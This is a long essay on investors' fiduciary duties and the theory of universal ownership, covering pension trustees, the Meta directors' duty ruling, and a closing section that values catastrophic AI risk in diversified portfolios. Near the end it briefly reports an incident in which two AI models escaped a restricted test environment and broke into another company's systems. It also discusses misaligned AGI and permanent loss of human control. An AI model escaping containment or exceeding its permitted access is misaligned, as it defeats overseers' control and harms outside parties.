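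*A Legal Framework for Impact* (2021), a study of 11 jurisdictions by the law firm Freshfields, gives the broadest support for a duty to act. It distinguishes investors who pursue a social goal for its own sake from those who pursue it as a means to a financial return. It concludes that if an environmental or social problem poses a material risk to an investor's financial objectives, the investor will generally have to consider what, if anything, it can do to reduce the risk, and then act accordingly.

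This comes closest to the claim that trustees must reduce systemic risk, but an investor who investigates properly and finds that it can do nothing useful has still complied. In Gosling's terms, the duty to act begins only once a goal has passed the value and efficacy tests. No court has to follow Freshfields' opinion, which it wrote for the PRI, UNEP FI and a foundation that promotes sustainable investing.

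### When one manager runs many funds

A pension fund with a single pool of assets can set its gains against its losses, because both belong to the same members. An asset manager runs many funds with different investors and owes duties to all of them.

Suppose that pressure on oil companies lowers the price of energy shares by 20% and raises all other shares by 1%. If $w$ is the proportion of a fund in energy shares, the fund's value changes by

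$$(1-w)\times 1\% \;-\; w\times 20\% .$$

| Fund | Energy shares | Change in value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology fund | 0% | +1.0% |
| Broad market fund | 4% | +0.2% |
| Index of a country with large oil companies | 10% | −1.1% |
| Energy fund | 100% | −20.0% |

A fund gains only if it has less than about 4.8% of its assets in energy. If the manager had $1 trillion in the market fund and $5 billion in the energy fund, the market fund would gain $1.6 billion and the energy fund would lose $1 billion. The manager's clients would be $600 million better off in total, but the energy fund's investors never agreed to give up a fifth of their investment for investors in another fund.

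Tallarita simulated how an emissions cut would affect different portfolios. He concluded that managers who advise dozens of index funds with conflicting interests face fiduciary conflicts serious enough to hamper any ambitious climate strategy. Kahan and Rock make the legal argument that if a manager centrally runs a strategy that sacrifices some companies for others, it will very likely sacrifice some portfolios for others too. Such a strategy conflicts with the manager's duties to the clients who lose and with its business of serving many kinds of client. The same problem arises with banks, since a fund that held only bank shares might object if its manager voted for caution, as Gordon proposes.

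One solution is to let each fund vote its own shares. The market fund could support a measure that the energy fund opposes, and its side might still win because it holds many more shares. This suits Gordon's version of the theory, which bases stewardship on the diversified fund rather than on all the wealth a firm manages. This approach works less well for private meetings, where the same staff may speak for every fund.

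Pension funds have a milder form of the problem. Kahan and Rock point out that CalPERS and other funds keep separate pools for different beneficiaries and invest them differently. A trustee of one pool with one set of members is in the best legal position to act as a universal owner.

How an investor describes its purpose matters too. In December 2021 The Shareholder Commons submitted a shareholder proposal at BlackRock calling for a shift to portfolio primacy. Tallarita quotes the group's aim of putting vital environmental and social systems ahead of "individual company profits". A manager that described its own aims in those words, without explaining how clients would gain, would give a plaintiff like Spence much of his case.

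### Strong evidence and almost no influence

Suppose a trustee of a $5 billion pension fund has strong evidence of a 20% chance that a banking collapse will cut the fund's value by 40%, or $2 billion, within ten years. The fund owns a tiny fraction of each large bank. A campaign to make the banks safer would cost $500,000, and the trustee's advisers think it would lower the chance of a collapse by one in a million.

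The campaign is worth about $2,000 to the fund ($2 billion multiplied by one millionth). To justify its cost, it would have to lower the chance of collapse by 0.025 percentage points, which is 250 times as much as it does. Prudence doesn't require the trustee to pay for this campaign and probably forbids it. Better evidence about the size of the danger wouldn't change the answer much. Even if the collapse would certainly destroy the whole fund, lowering its probability by one in a million would be worth only $5,000.

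Prudence does require her to look into the matter, take advice from people who understand banks and record her reasons. She may find a cheaper option, such as a letter to the regulator or a share of a joint campaign. If it costs $500 and has the same small effect, it is a good use of members' money. She can also ask the fund's asset manager how it votes at banks' shareholder meetings, which costs almost nothing.

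She should also consider whether the fund can protect itself, which requires no influence over anyone. If she moved $500 million from shares into government bonds that would keep their value in a collapse, the fund would lose $200 million less if the collapse came. But if there were no collapse and shares earned three percentage points a year more than bonds, the move would cost at least $150 million over a decade. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain is $40 million and the loss is $120 million. This is probably a bad trade for members in their twenties, but it could be sensible for a fund that has to pay most of its pensions within a few years. Target-date funds, which American's plans also offered, automatically reduce risk in this way as members approach retirement.

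In the United States, the trustee would probably not be liable for imprudence if she did less than this. American Airlines won on prudence because Spence couldn't point to anyone who did more. If few trustees work on systemic risk, one who ignores it is following normal practice, and the standard will rise only after enough others change. A separate Department of Labor proposal from March 2026, *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives*, would add a safe harbor that protects fiduciaries from liability when they choose the funds on a 401(k) menu, if they meet certain conditions.

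A member who sued the trustee for doing nothing would also struggle to win damages. The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, in its final judgment in Spence's case, required proof that the breach had caused the plans an actual loss. If the campaign would have changed the odds of a collapse by one in a million, the collapse would almost certainly have happened anyway.

However, having little influence does not excuse a trustee's disloyalty. O'Connor wrote that a fiduciary's loyalty does not depend on whether its efforts to influence BlackRock could have succeeded. The trustee does her job if she stays silent because a $500,000 campaign would waste members' money, but she breaches her duty if her reason is that one of the banks lends to her employer, even if speaking up would have made no difference to anyone's pension.

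## Why company directors owe no duty to the wider portfolio

A trustee can have good legal grounds for pressing a company to change and still fail, because the decision belongs to the company's directors, who owe their duties to someone else. Delaware is the most important American state for company law. In 2024 its Court of Chancery, which hears business disputes without a jury, ruled that directors do not have to look after their shareholders' other investments.

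### The case against Meta

In October 2022 James McRitchie, an investor known for filing shareholder proposals, sued the directors of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The Shareholder Commons supported the suit, according to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024).

McRitchie argued that Meta's directors had to weigh the harm the company did to the whole economy. Sensible investors diversify, and institutions, most of them broadly diversified, owned about 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares. Their returns depend far more on the whole market than on Meta, and over time the market tends to follow the economy. Delaware directors owe duties to the corporation and its shareholders, and McRitchie reasoned that serving these shareholders means serving them as diversified investors.

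McRitchie's evidence of harm came from press reports about internal documents disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. According to Meta's own reports, Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. A change to Facebook's algorithm had increased engagement but also spread angrier and less truthful posts. McRitchie noted that the board cited $5 billion of spending on safety, while Meta spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021.

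Alexander explained in *Lawsuit Against Meta Invokes Modern Portfolio Theory To Protect Diversified Shareholders* that the suit claimed conduct that was good for Meta could leave most of its shareholders poorer. The suit did not claim that Meta owed duties to teenagers, or that the conduct was bad for Meta's finances.

McRitchie also argued that the directors had a conflict of interest. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, owned 13.6% of the company, and shares with extra votes gave him control. Outside directors had to hold at least $750,000 of Meta stock. Suppose Meta gains $10 billion by doing $30 billion of damage to other companies. Zuckerberg gains $1.36 billion and, if he owns little else, loses almost nothing. An investor with 1% of every company loses $200 million overall.

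The alleged conflict mattered because it would have changed how a court reviews directors' decisions. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted in good faith and with proper information, and does not second-guess them. Directors with a conflict may instead have to prove that their actions were entirely fair. On McRitchie's theory, Meta's directors would have had to prove that their business model did not harm the economy, unless they first diversified their own wealth.

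In case the court thought this too large a change for every company, he proposed trying the rule only at "systemically significant" companies, whose operations have an outsized effect on the economy. His main example was Meta.

### Why the claim failed

In *James McRitchie v. Mark Zuckerberg, et al*, the defendants agreed that they ran Meta for the benefit of its shareholders as shareholders in Meta, and said the law required them to. The judge, Laster (2024), ruled in their favour on April 30, holding that directors owe duties to shareholders as investors in that company, not as owners of other companies. No Delaware court had stated this single-firm rule before, and Laster thought this was because it had been too obvious to state.

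He therefore had to infer the rule from cases about other disputes. One of the most useful is *Revlon*, a takeover fight from the 1980s. Revlon's board favoured a bidder who promised to support the price of the company's notes (a kind of debt). The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty, because by then they should have been seeking the best price for shareholders. Yet Revlon had issued those notes to its own shareholders only weeks earlier, in exchange for some of their shares, so many people probably still held both. If directors had to protect shareholders' other investments, the court should have taken the notes into account.

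Other takeover cases support the same conclusion. When Tesla bought SolarCity, the courts asked whether the deal was fair to Tesla's shareholders, without considering whether those shareholders also owned SolarCity. Courts also tend to treat a director's large shareholding as a reason to trust her, since she gains when the company does. McRitchie's conflict argument would have made that shareholding a reason to distrust her.

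The rule is also old. In 1832 a New York court held that directors who had speculated in stocks with capital meant for coal mining could be personally liable for misusing the company's funds. Laster drew on this history to argue that shareholders entrust a company with a particular sum of capital, which its directors must protect and grow, and do not put the rest of their savings in the directors' care.

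A trial court cannot overturn Delaware Supreme Court decisions that rest on the single-firm rule, so Laster had no power to adopt McRitchie's rule even if he had agreed with it. The same objection applies to the proposal to test the rule at the largest companies.

He did not like the idea much. He agreed that externalities are a serious concern but thought regulation was the better remedy. Directors of Delaware companies may not break the law for profit, even when the fine would be smaller than the gain, so Delaware company law already supports whatever rules governments make. Delaware could not easily go further, because it has only about a million people and can't force anyone to incorporate there. If it made directors answerable for the whole economy, companies that objected could move to another state.

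### How deep the rule goes

Kahan and Rock had described the single-firm rule a year earlier, and Laster borrowed their phrase "deep architecture" for its place in company law. Kahan and Rock argue that the rule doesn't depend on putting shareholders first. Some states let directors consider employees and creditors too, but only as employees and creditors of that company. Condon's plan for Exxon would be harder to justify under such a law, because workers who lost their jobs would have no large portfolio to offset the loss.

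The exception is a wholly owned subsidiary, whose directors may serve the parent company's wider interests because it has no other shareholders to harm. If outsiders own even part of the subsidiary, its directors must pursue its own interests. A universal owner that wants Exxon to shrink for the sake of other companies is in effect asking Exxon's board to treat it as Exxon's only shareholder.

Shareholders have much more freedom than directors. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Bershad v. Curtiss-Wright* (1987) that shareholders may vote for personal profit or even on a whim, as long as they breach no duty to other shareholders. Normally only a controlling shareholder owes such a duty. So an index fund could vote against a bank merger because the merger would make the financial system more fragile, even if the fund agreed it would make both banks more valuable.

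Electing directors to sacrifice a company's interests for the wider portfolio is riskier. In Kahan and Rock's example, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street elect new boards at Exxon and Chevron. Other shareholders could sue the new directors for acting in bad faith, and a Delaware company cannot shield its directors from damages for that. (Kahan and Rock apply Delaware law, although Exxon was a New Jersey company at the time.) The shareholders could also sue the three asset managers, either as a group that controlled the company or for aiding and abetting the directors' breach.

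The claim about control became weaker in March 2025, when Delaware amended its company law. A group with neither a majority of the votes nor the right to choose most of the board now needs at least a third of the votes to count as a controller, and Kahan and Rock put the three managers' combined stake at around 20% to 25%. The amendments did not change to whom directors owe their duties.

Kahan and Rock doubt that any legislature will make directors owe a duty to the wider portfolio. Such a rule would make being a public company less attractive, since private rivals could profit from public companies' sacrifices. Delaware depends on public companies for taxes and legal work. They also argue that a coalition strong enough to rewrite company law would do better to push for direct regulation.

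### Gordon's reply

In his 2023 answer to Kahan and Rock, Gordon claims only that directors may serve diversified shareholders, not that they must. His main evidence is that courts already let boards accommodate controlling shareholders, whose interests often extend beyond the company.

In *Sinclair Oil v. Levien* (1971), Sinclair Oil controlled a Venezuelan subsidiary, Sinven, which also had outside shareholders. Sinclair made Sinven pay out nearly all its profits as dividends and used its share to look for oil elsewhere, which left Sinven without the money to expand. The Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule and allowed the dividends, because every shareholder had received the same amount per share. Gordon asks why, if a board may serve a controller's wider plans, it may not do the same for a diversified majority. Outside investors could hardly be surprised if it did,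 since they know who owns most large companies.

He adds that boards already do this when they keep companies focused and pay out spare cash, as diversified investors prefer. After the Meta ruling, Gordon wrote in *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that Laster was right to reject a duty but the opinion's rhetoric "goes too far in its insistence on an exclusively firm-specific focus".

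*Sinclair* gives Gordon's argument less support than it needs. Sinven's outside shareholders got their dividends and could invest them wherever they liked. If Exxon pumps less oil to protect other companies, an investor who owns only Exxon loses as much per share as BlackRock does but has no share in the other companies' gains. The same court treated Sinclair's handling of a contract with Sinven as self-dealing because only the parent benefited. A deliberate sacrifice by Exxon looks more like the contract than the dividends.

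Gordon's other controller case, *Mendel v. Carroll* (1994), has a similar limit. A family refused to sell its controlling stake to a higher bidder, and the court would not order the board to dilute the family's votes. The decision protects an owner's choice about its own shares, but it doesn't show that directors may make the company worth less.

Courts sometimes rule against controllers. According to Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*, the Chancery Court stopped the internet company Cloudflare from restructuring its shares to preserve its founders' control. It found that shareholders had a reasonable chance of proving that a board committee had acted to appease the founders rather than to advance the company's interests. The ruling is not final. Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reports that the court let Cloudflare seek immediate review,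 and that it set a January hearing in a similar dispute over Meta's plan to create nonvoting shares.

Gordon's argument from the business judgment rule itself is stronger. Suppose a board replaces a polluting but legal chemical plant with a cleaner, less profitable one. Gordon doubts that any shareholder could successfully sue, and he is probably right. The directors could honestly think that the cleaner plant protects the company's reputation. They may also choose how far ahead to look, so they could cut emissions for fear of a climate disaster that would ruin their own company along with others.

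Little in the Meta opinion conflicts with this. Laster wrote that directors can and should consider effects on society when they bear on the company's long-term value, and that a company that keeps harming the economy may become a pariah. He described Gordon's view of the business judgment rule without disputing it. But he also wrote that loyal directors must sincerely try to maximise the value of their own company.

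The judge didn't need to decide what happens when directors choose to help diversified investors, because Meta's directors had not tried to. Another judge could side with Gordon. Until one does, directors are fairly safe if they honestly believe that the company will gain in the long run, but they take a real legal risk if they admit that it will lose. In Gordon's own example, a fund backs a cautious bank against an activist. The bank's directors would be fairly safe, since they can easily believe that avoiding collapse is good for the bank.

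### When a trustee asks a board to accept a loss

Suppose a chemical company could switch to a cleaner process that would cost it $1 billion and save other companies $3 billion. A pension fund that owns 0.1% of every company would gain $2 million overall, so its trustee has a good reason to ask for the switch. But the chemical company's directors have a duty to refuse if their company would only lose from it. Rissman's *When Fiduciaries Collide* calls such a standoff a paradox, because the trustee and the directors would all be doing their jobs.

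Whether the directors may agree to the switch depends on how they think it would affect their own company. If they think the old process carries a 40% chance of a lawsuit costing $3 billion, the switch saves $1.2 billion on average and they can agree to it. If they put the chance at 20%, it saves only $600 million, which leaves the company $400 million worse off. Under the single-firm rule they must then refuse, even though the fund would still gain. Nobody can estimate such chances precisely, and courts leave the estimate to the board. Directors therefore have a good deal of room when the cost is moderate and the future is uncertain, but almost none when the plan would obviously wipe out a fifth of the company's value.

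The trustee may ask for the switch, support a shareholder proposal or vote against the directors. Most such proposals are only advisory. Kahan and Rock point out that the more openly investors say they want a change for the sake of their other holdings, the harder it is for directors to agree. In 2021 BNP Paribas Asset Management asked Exxon to report on whether its lobbying fitted the goals of the Paris climate agreement. Kahan and Rock think the real purpose was to benefit the public and other companies by stopping Exxon from lobbying against the agreement. BlackRock supported the proposal but cited the risk to Exxon's reputation.

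A trustee needs to show a gain to the portfolio in her own records, but she needs to give the board a reason that concerns the company. Both reasons can be true, in which case she can give each one honestly. If she knows of no reason that concerns the company, she shouldn't invent one, and she would do better to ask a regulator for a rule that covers the whole industry.

Voting directors out may not work either. Rissman notes that directors who fail to win a majority may have to offer their resignations, but the rest of the board can reject those resignations.

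### Changing the charter

Laster pointed out that a company can opt out of the single-firm rule through its charter, the document that creates it and sets its basic rules. He named three parts of the Delaware General Corporation Law that allow this and drafted a sample clause for each:

| Provision | What a charter can do under it | Laster's sample clause, in brief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 102(a)(3) | Limit the company's purpose | Pursue only businesses that benefit diversified investors and don't profit at the economy's expense |
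| Section 102(b)(1) | Define and limit the powers of the company and its directors | Use those powers solely for the welfare of diversified investors |
| Section 141(a) | Change the board's powers and duties | Owe all duties to shareholders "as diversified investors" |

The third is the most direct, though Laster said only that it "would seem to" shift the directors' duties. He compared it to the law on public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Laster's clauses are narrower because they would still serve only shareholders. Some AI developers are public benefit corporations.

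A trustee can't impose any of this on an existing company. The board has to propose a charter amendment and shareholders have to approve it, so at Meta no amendment could pass without Zuckerberg's votes. Investors have also shown little support for the nearest alternative, which is converting to a public benefit corporation. The Shareholder Commons filed 15 proposals asking for this in the 2021 season. According to Rissman, they generally won 2% to 3% of the vote, with a high of 12% at Yelp. He knows of only two public companies that have converted, Veeva Systems and United Therapeutics, and of none since 2021.

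Founders who adopt such clauses seem unlikely to raise money more cheaply, although Laster suggested they could because diversified investors would prefer their shares. Suppose a new company promises to give up $100 million of profit to save other companies $300 million. A diversified investor gets her part of the $300 million through her other shares, whether or not she buys any in the new company. She would therefore pay less for its shares, and its founders would bear most of the cost of the promise.

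## Catastrophic AI risk in a diversified portfolio

A severe enough AI catastrophe would destroy the value of almost everything a universal owner holds, including its shares in the company that caused it. AI therefore seems an ideal case for the theory, with two limitations. The financial argument is weaker for the very worst outcomes, and the founders of Alphabet and Meta control most of the votes at their companies, so other shareholders can't outvote them.

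### A rough value test

A quick version of Gosling's value test for AI needs only three guesses. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, in the coming decades. If so, suppose there is a 50% chance that the AGI is misaligned, which means that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. And suppose that a misaligned AGI has a 50% chance of wiping out all of investors' assets. The expected loss is

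$$0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.05,$$

or 5% of the portfolio. If AI companies make up 20% of the portfolio, the owner could give up 25% of their value to remove the risk and break even, since a quarter of 20% is also 5%.

Other guesses give a similar expected loss. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, cited in Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the median respondent gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving, and a 10% chance of ending in disaster if it does, the expected loss is 8%.

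No shareholder proposal is going to remove the whole risk, though. Let $q$ be the expected loss, $w$ the AI companies' weight in the portfolio and $r$ the fraction of the risk that an intervention removes. The largest fraction of the AI companies' value worth giving up is

$$\frac{r\,q}{w} .$$

At the end of 2025, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta made up roughly a quarter of the S&P 500. With $w$ at 25%, removing all the risk is worth 20% of the AI companies' value, and removing a tenth of it is worth 2%. These percentages fall as $w$ rises, but removing a tenth of the risk is worth $500 million to a $100 billion fund whatever the weight.

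Some of that sacrifice would be in the AI companies' own interest, because the catastrophe would make their shares worthless too. If they could remove a tenth of the risk by acting together, each would gain 0.5% of its own value. Directors bound by the single-firm rule could therefore accept a cost of up to 0.5%, while a diversified owner would want them to accept up to 2%. The theory of universal ownership matters only for costs between those two figures.

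### Timing, delay and the gains from AI

The 5% is a single loss over several decades, so the sacrifice that balances it is also made only once. Spread evenly over 20 years, the risk comes to about 0.26% of the portfolio a year. An owner with a quarter of its money in AI companies could give up about one percentage point of those companies' annual return to remove all of the risk, or a tenth of a point to remove a tenth of it. Giving up 20 points every year would cost the owner nearly everything it had invested in them.

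The model also treats a loss decades away as if it happened today. If dividends grow by 3% a year and investors require a return of 7%, the dividends of the next 20 years account for 53% of a share's current price. A catastrophe in year 20 would destroy only the other 47%. The expected loss then falls from 5% to about 2.3%, and removing a tenth of the risk is worth 0.9% of the AI companies' value instead of 2%.

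A bigger omission is the value AI could add. The model also includes a 10% chance of AGI that works as intended. If such AGI doubled the portfolio's value, that chance would add 10% in expectation, twice the original expected loss. Suppose a precaution removes a tenth of the risk but delays AGI by a year. At a discount rate of 7%, the delay costs about 6.5% of the expected gain, or 0.65% of the portfolio. The lower risk is worth only 0.5% of the portfolio, so the precaution fails the value test.

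But suppose the precaution turns every catastrophe it prevents into a success. Investors then have a doubled portfolio where they would have had nothing, so the lower risk is worth 1% and the precaution justifies its cost. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. Leakage could also shrink the benefit if unlisted or foreign developers carried on at full speed.

Precautions that cause little delay are much easier for a fund to justify. Alphabet earned $132 billion in 2025, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. Spending another $1 billion a year on security and outside testing would take less than 1% of that. To support this spending, a fund would need only modest confidence that it reduced the risk.

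### When no beneficiary is left

The last guess in the model, the chance that investors lose everything, covers both disasters in which people survive but lose their savings and disasters that nobody survives.

A pension fund's accounts are a poor measure of the harm of human extinction. A fund that pays members a pension for life owes less when they die early. If everyone died at once, it would have no pensions to pay and no use for its assets. Members' lives matter far more than their pensions, but the benefits that ERISA protects are financial.

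A trustee could reply that a lower risk of extinction would raise share prices today. Suppose investors require a return 4 percentage points above the growth rate of dividends, and then come to believe that there is a 0.25% chance of extinction each year. The standard formula divides the dividend by that gap, which the added risk widens to 4.25 points, so the price falls from 25 times the dividend to about 23.5. Removing the risk would reverse this 6% loss.

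This is a gain for a member who is about to sell, but it adds nothing to the dividends that surviving members would have received anyway, and younger members would pay more for the shares they have yet to buy. The gain also depends on investors already believing in the risk.

Even if investors believed in the risk, they would have no reason to mark down the company that created it more than any other. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, start from the standard idea that an asset's price depends on how much investors will value its payoff in each possible future. After extinction, they value every payoff at zero. Let $p$ be the chance of extinction before some date, and let $a$ and $b$ be what investors would pay for two assets due on that date if they were sure to survive. The ratio of the two prices is

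$$\frac{(1-p)\,a}{(1-p)\,b} = \frac{a}{b} .$$

The risk that an AI developer kills everybody cancels out when investors compare its shares with those of other companies. If a reckless developer raises $p$ from 1% to 10%, its own shares and a brewery's fall by the same proportion, provided that they pay out at the same dates. Investors can mark down a company that might go bankrupt after an accident, but this risk gives them no reason to mark down the developer more than the brewery.

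Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that taking the risk of extinction seriously may even weaken the motive to prevent it. People can partly offset their own mortality by having children who will enjoy the future, but extinction would kill the children too. A higher risk of extinction therefore makes everyone more impatient, which makes a project that pays off in 30 years look less worthwhile.

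If the yearly risk is a constant $M$, humanity can expect to survive about $1/M$ more years. Lowering the risk from 2% to 1% adds 50 years, while lowering it from 10% to 9% adds about one. This supports Growiec and Prettner's conclusion for small reductions. But halving the risk doubles the expected time from either starting point, so the paradox is not a reason to give up on large reductions.

A trustee has a firmer case for trying to prevent disasters that her members would survive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI-assisted pandemic or cyberattack permanently cuts the portfolio's value by 30% in the next 20 years. The expected loss, before discounting, is 3%. Surviving members would bear all of the loss through smaller pensions. Precautions such as better security and independent testing might reduce both this risk and the risk of extinction, and the trustee would need to count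 only the first to justify them.

### What interest rates can show

If share prices cannot isolate the risk of extinction, interest rates might do better, because they reflect how much people value money in the future compared with money now. In a standard model, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is roughly

$$\text{real rate} = \rho + h + \gamma g ,$$

where $\rho$ is ordinary impatience, $h$ the yearly chance of extinction, $g$ the expected growth of consumption and $\gamma$ a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer save less, and so do people who expect to be dead. In both cases borrowers have to offer more to attract savings.

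Chow and colleagues conclude that long-term real rates should rise sharply if investors expect AI to cause either extinction or explosive growth, defined as at least 30% a year. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report the same conclusion from the 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper. With $\gamma$ equal to 1, a two-point rise in expected growth and a 2% yearly chance of extinction have the same effect on rates. Investors could therefore infer from a jump in rates that something enormous was coming, but not whether it was good. The effect on share prices is even less clear, since growth raises profits but higher interest rates make future profits worth less today.

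The evidence so far fits the simple model poorly. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds *fell* around these dates, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases that led forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus to expect AGI sooner.

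In a simple model with $\gamma$ set to 2, the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. An extreme outcome here means either extinction or an economy so abundant that money stops mattering. It seems unlikely that faster AI progress made investors less worried about extinction and changed nothing else.

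Caleb Maresca has a different explanation, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this can happen if the gains go to people who own risky assets, because the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may then expect to consume less. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. Bond prices give a trustee decent evidence that investors take advanced AI seriously, but not a probability of extinction that she could use in the value test.

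### When profits rise and people lose

AI could also raise the value of a portfolio while making its beneficiaries poorer. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a sudden leap in AI that raises total output by 50% but halves the share that goes to ordinary households. Their consumption falls by 25%, since half of 150% is 75%. Dividends more than triple at AI companies and rise by 20% at other listed companies. Total dividends from listed companies rise by 50%, so an owner who looked only at the portfolio would consider the outcome a success.

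Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper from his outline. He warns in the preface that Proposition 3 is wrong as stated because of how it includes extinction. Without extinction risk, the proposition holds, and households may sensibly want to block AI development that would probably benefit them, because they cannot insure against the bad case.

Chen attributes part of the high price of AI shares to the partial insurance they offer. If the leap has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares in the model trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times. If a fifth of such leaps lead to extinction, the figures drop to 20.5 and 12.0, because investors would not be alive to benefit from the insurance in those cases.

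A pension fund could therefore help members whose jobs are at risk by holding AI shares, but most workers would get little protection. For example, a member might earn $50,000 a year and have $60,000 in her pension, a quarter of it in AI companies. If share prices rose in line with dividends in Chen's model, her pension would gain about $42,000, which is less than one year's pay. The fund would also have a larger stake in the profits of the companies that had replaced her.

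A permanent loss of human control could be worse than this without showing up in the accounts. Companies might keep producing and reporting profits while people had no say in what those companies did. A trustee who wants to prevent that outcome needs a reason other than the value of the portfolio.

### What shareholders have voted on

Investors have begun to vote on AI proposals, though rarely out of concern about catastrophic risk. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, reports in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026.

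The table gives the official counts for the main proposals on AI and data, taken from Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) and from the analysis of Alphabet's meeting that uses the equivalent filing. Both companies have a class of shares that carry ten votes per share, held mostly by founders and other insiders. The last column estimates the result among other shareholders by assuming that holders of the ten-vote shares voted all of those shares against the proposal.

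| Proposal | For (millions) | Against (millions) | Support | Estimated support without ten-vote shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet: oversight of data used to train AI | 1,511 | 10,807 | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: AI-generated misinformation | 1,146 | 11,180 | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: handling of users' and cloud customers' data | 744 | 11,588 | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Alphabet: AI oversight by the audit committee | 461 | 11,863 | 3.7% | 11.5% |
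| Alphabet: water use and AI | 185 | 12,131 | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Meta: oversight of data used in AI | 504 | 4,447 | 10.1% | 32.6% |
| Meta: data protection and AI chatbots | 328 | 4,629 | 6.6% | 21.2% |

None of these proposals is about extinction or loss of control. The closest, on Alphabet's audit committee, concerned AI risks to "the human rights of users and other stakeholders", according to PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Alphabet opposed it partly on the grounds that it had set up a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. Shareholder pressure may have contributed to the committee's creation, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

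Norway's fund is about as close to a universal owner as any investor, and its record is mixed. Norges Bank Investment Management voted against the audit committee proposal, saying it saw no significant gaps in how Alphabet managed or reported the risk. It did not mention the fund's thousands of other holdings in that explanation. It backed the proposal on customers' data, which also covered governments' use of Google's cloud and AI, against management's wishes, as Nolan (2026) reported in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*. At Meta it supported five of the ten shareholder proposals, including one for an AI data privacy assessment, according to The Next Web's *Norway’s $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann’s reappointment*.

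### Who holds the votes

These proposals would have failed even if every outside shareholder had supported them. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about 53% of its votes. BlackRock, the largest disclosed outside holder, has 2.5%. At Meta, the founder holds 60.8% of the votes, according to Glass Lewis.

Outside shareholders want equal voting rights. A proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote won 31.1% support in 2026, or an estimated 96% excluding the ten-vote shares. A similar proposal at Meta won 26.4%, or about 85% by the same method. The adjusted figures are estimates because neither company publishes its results by share class. Railpen, which manages British railway workers' pensions, argued in *PRE-declaration* (2026) that Meta should do so.

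By the same estimates, none of the AI proposals in the table would have won even a majority of outside votes, so founder control is not the only obstacle. Shareholders want more power over these companies, but so far most have not wanted to use it on AI.

Pension funds also own stakes in unlisted AI developers. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Canadian public fund, joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025, as did the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar. Many other funds invest indirectly, through private equity and venture capital firms. Angelo Calvello, a pension trustee who writes for Institutional Investor, points out that these investors usually have no shareholder vote and learn only what the firm managing their money chooses to tell them.

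A public listing does not necessarily give investors much of a vote. At Anthropic, a trust has the power to elect a majority of the board, so an index fund that held the company's shares could ask questions but could not help replace most of the directors.

Calvello thinks asset owners should be asking many more questions. He cites an incident in July 2026 in which two OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He suggests asking a developer who outside the company can verify its safety controls, how quickly investors would learn of a failure, and whether anyone has the authority to halt a release and has ever used it. Asking these questions costs an asset owner almost nothing, so they easily pass the efficacy test. He also suggests that failing to ask might breach a trustee's duty, which goes too far, at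 least in the United States. Courts there judge a trustee's prudence against what other trustees do, and by his own account very few trustees ask.

Alex Friedman, co-founder of the data company Novata, proposes going further in the Irish Examiner's *The Pope has moral power but won't set the global agenda*. He wants large asset owners to agree to invest only in AI developers that meet common oversight standards, with independent safety audits for the riskiest. This is more likely to work with private developers than with listed ones, because a developer that has to raise billions in new money needs its investors' consent, much as coal companies needed their banks' consent.

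Friedman also seems too confident when he says his plan carries no antitrust risk because it relies on shared disclosure and benchmarks. Publishing anonymous data is probably safe, but a joint refusal to fund certain companies looks more like the coordination that Texas alleges in the coal case. Investors outside the agreement could also fund those companies.

A law would bind private and founder-controlled developers without a shareholder vote. Suppose a law removed a tenth of the risk and cost AI companies 1% of their value. Under the rough model, a $100 billion fund with a quarter of its money in those companies would gain $500 million from the lower risk and lose $250 million on its AI holdings, a net gain of $250 million. If the fund's lobbying raised the chance of the law passing by one in ten thousand, that lobbying would be worth $25,000 to the fund, which might pay for a well-researched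 submission but little campaigning.

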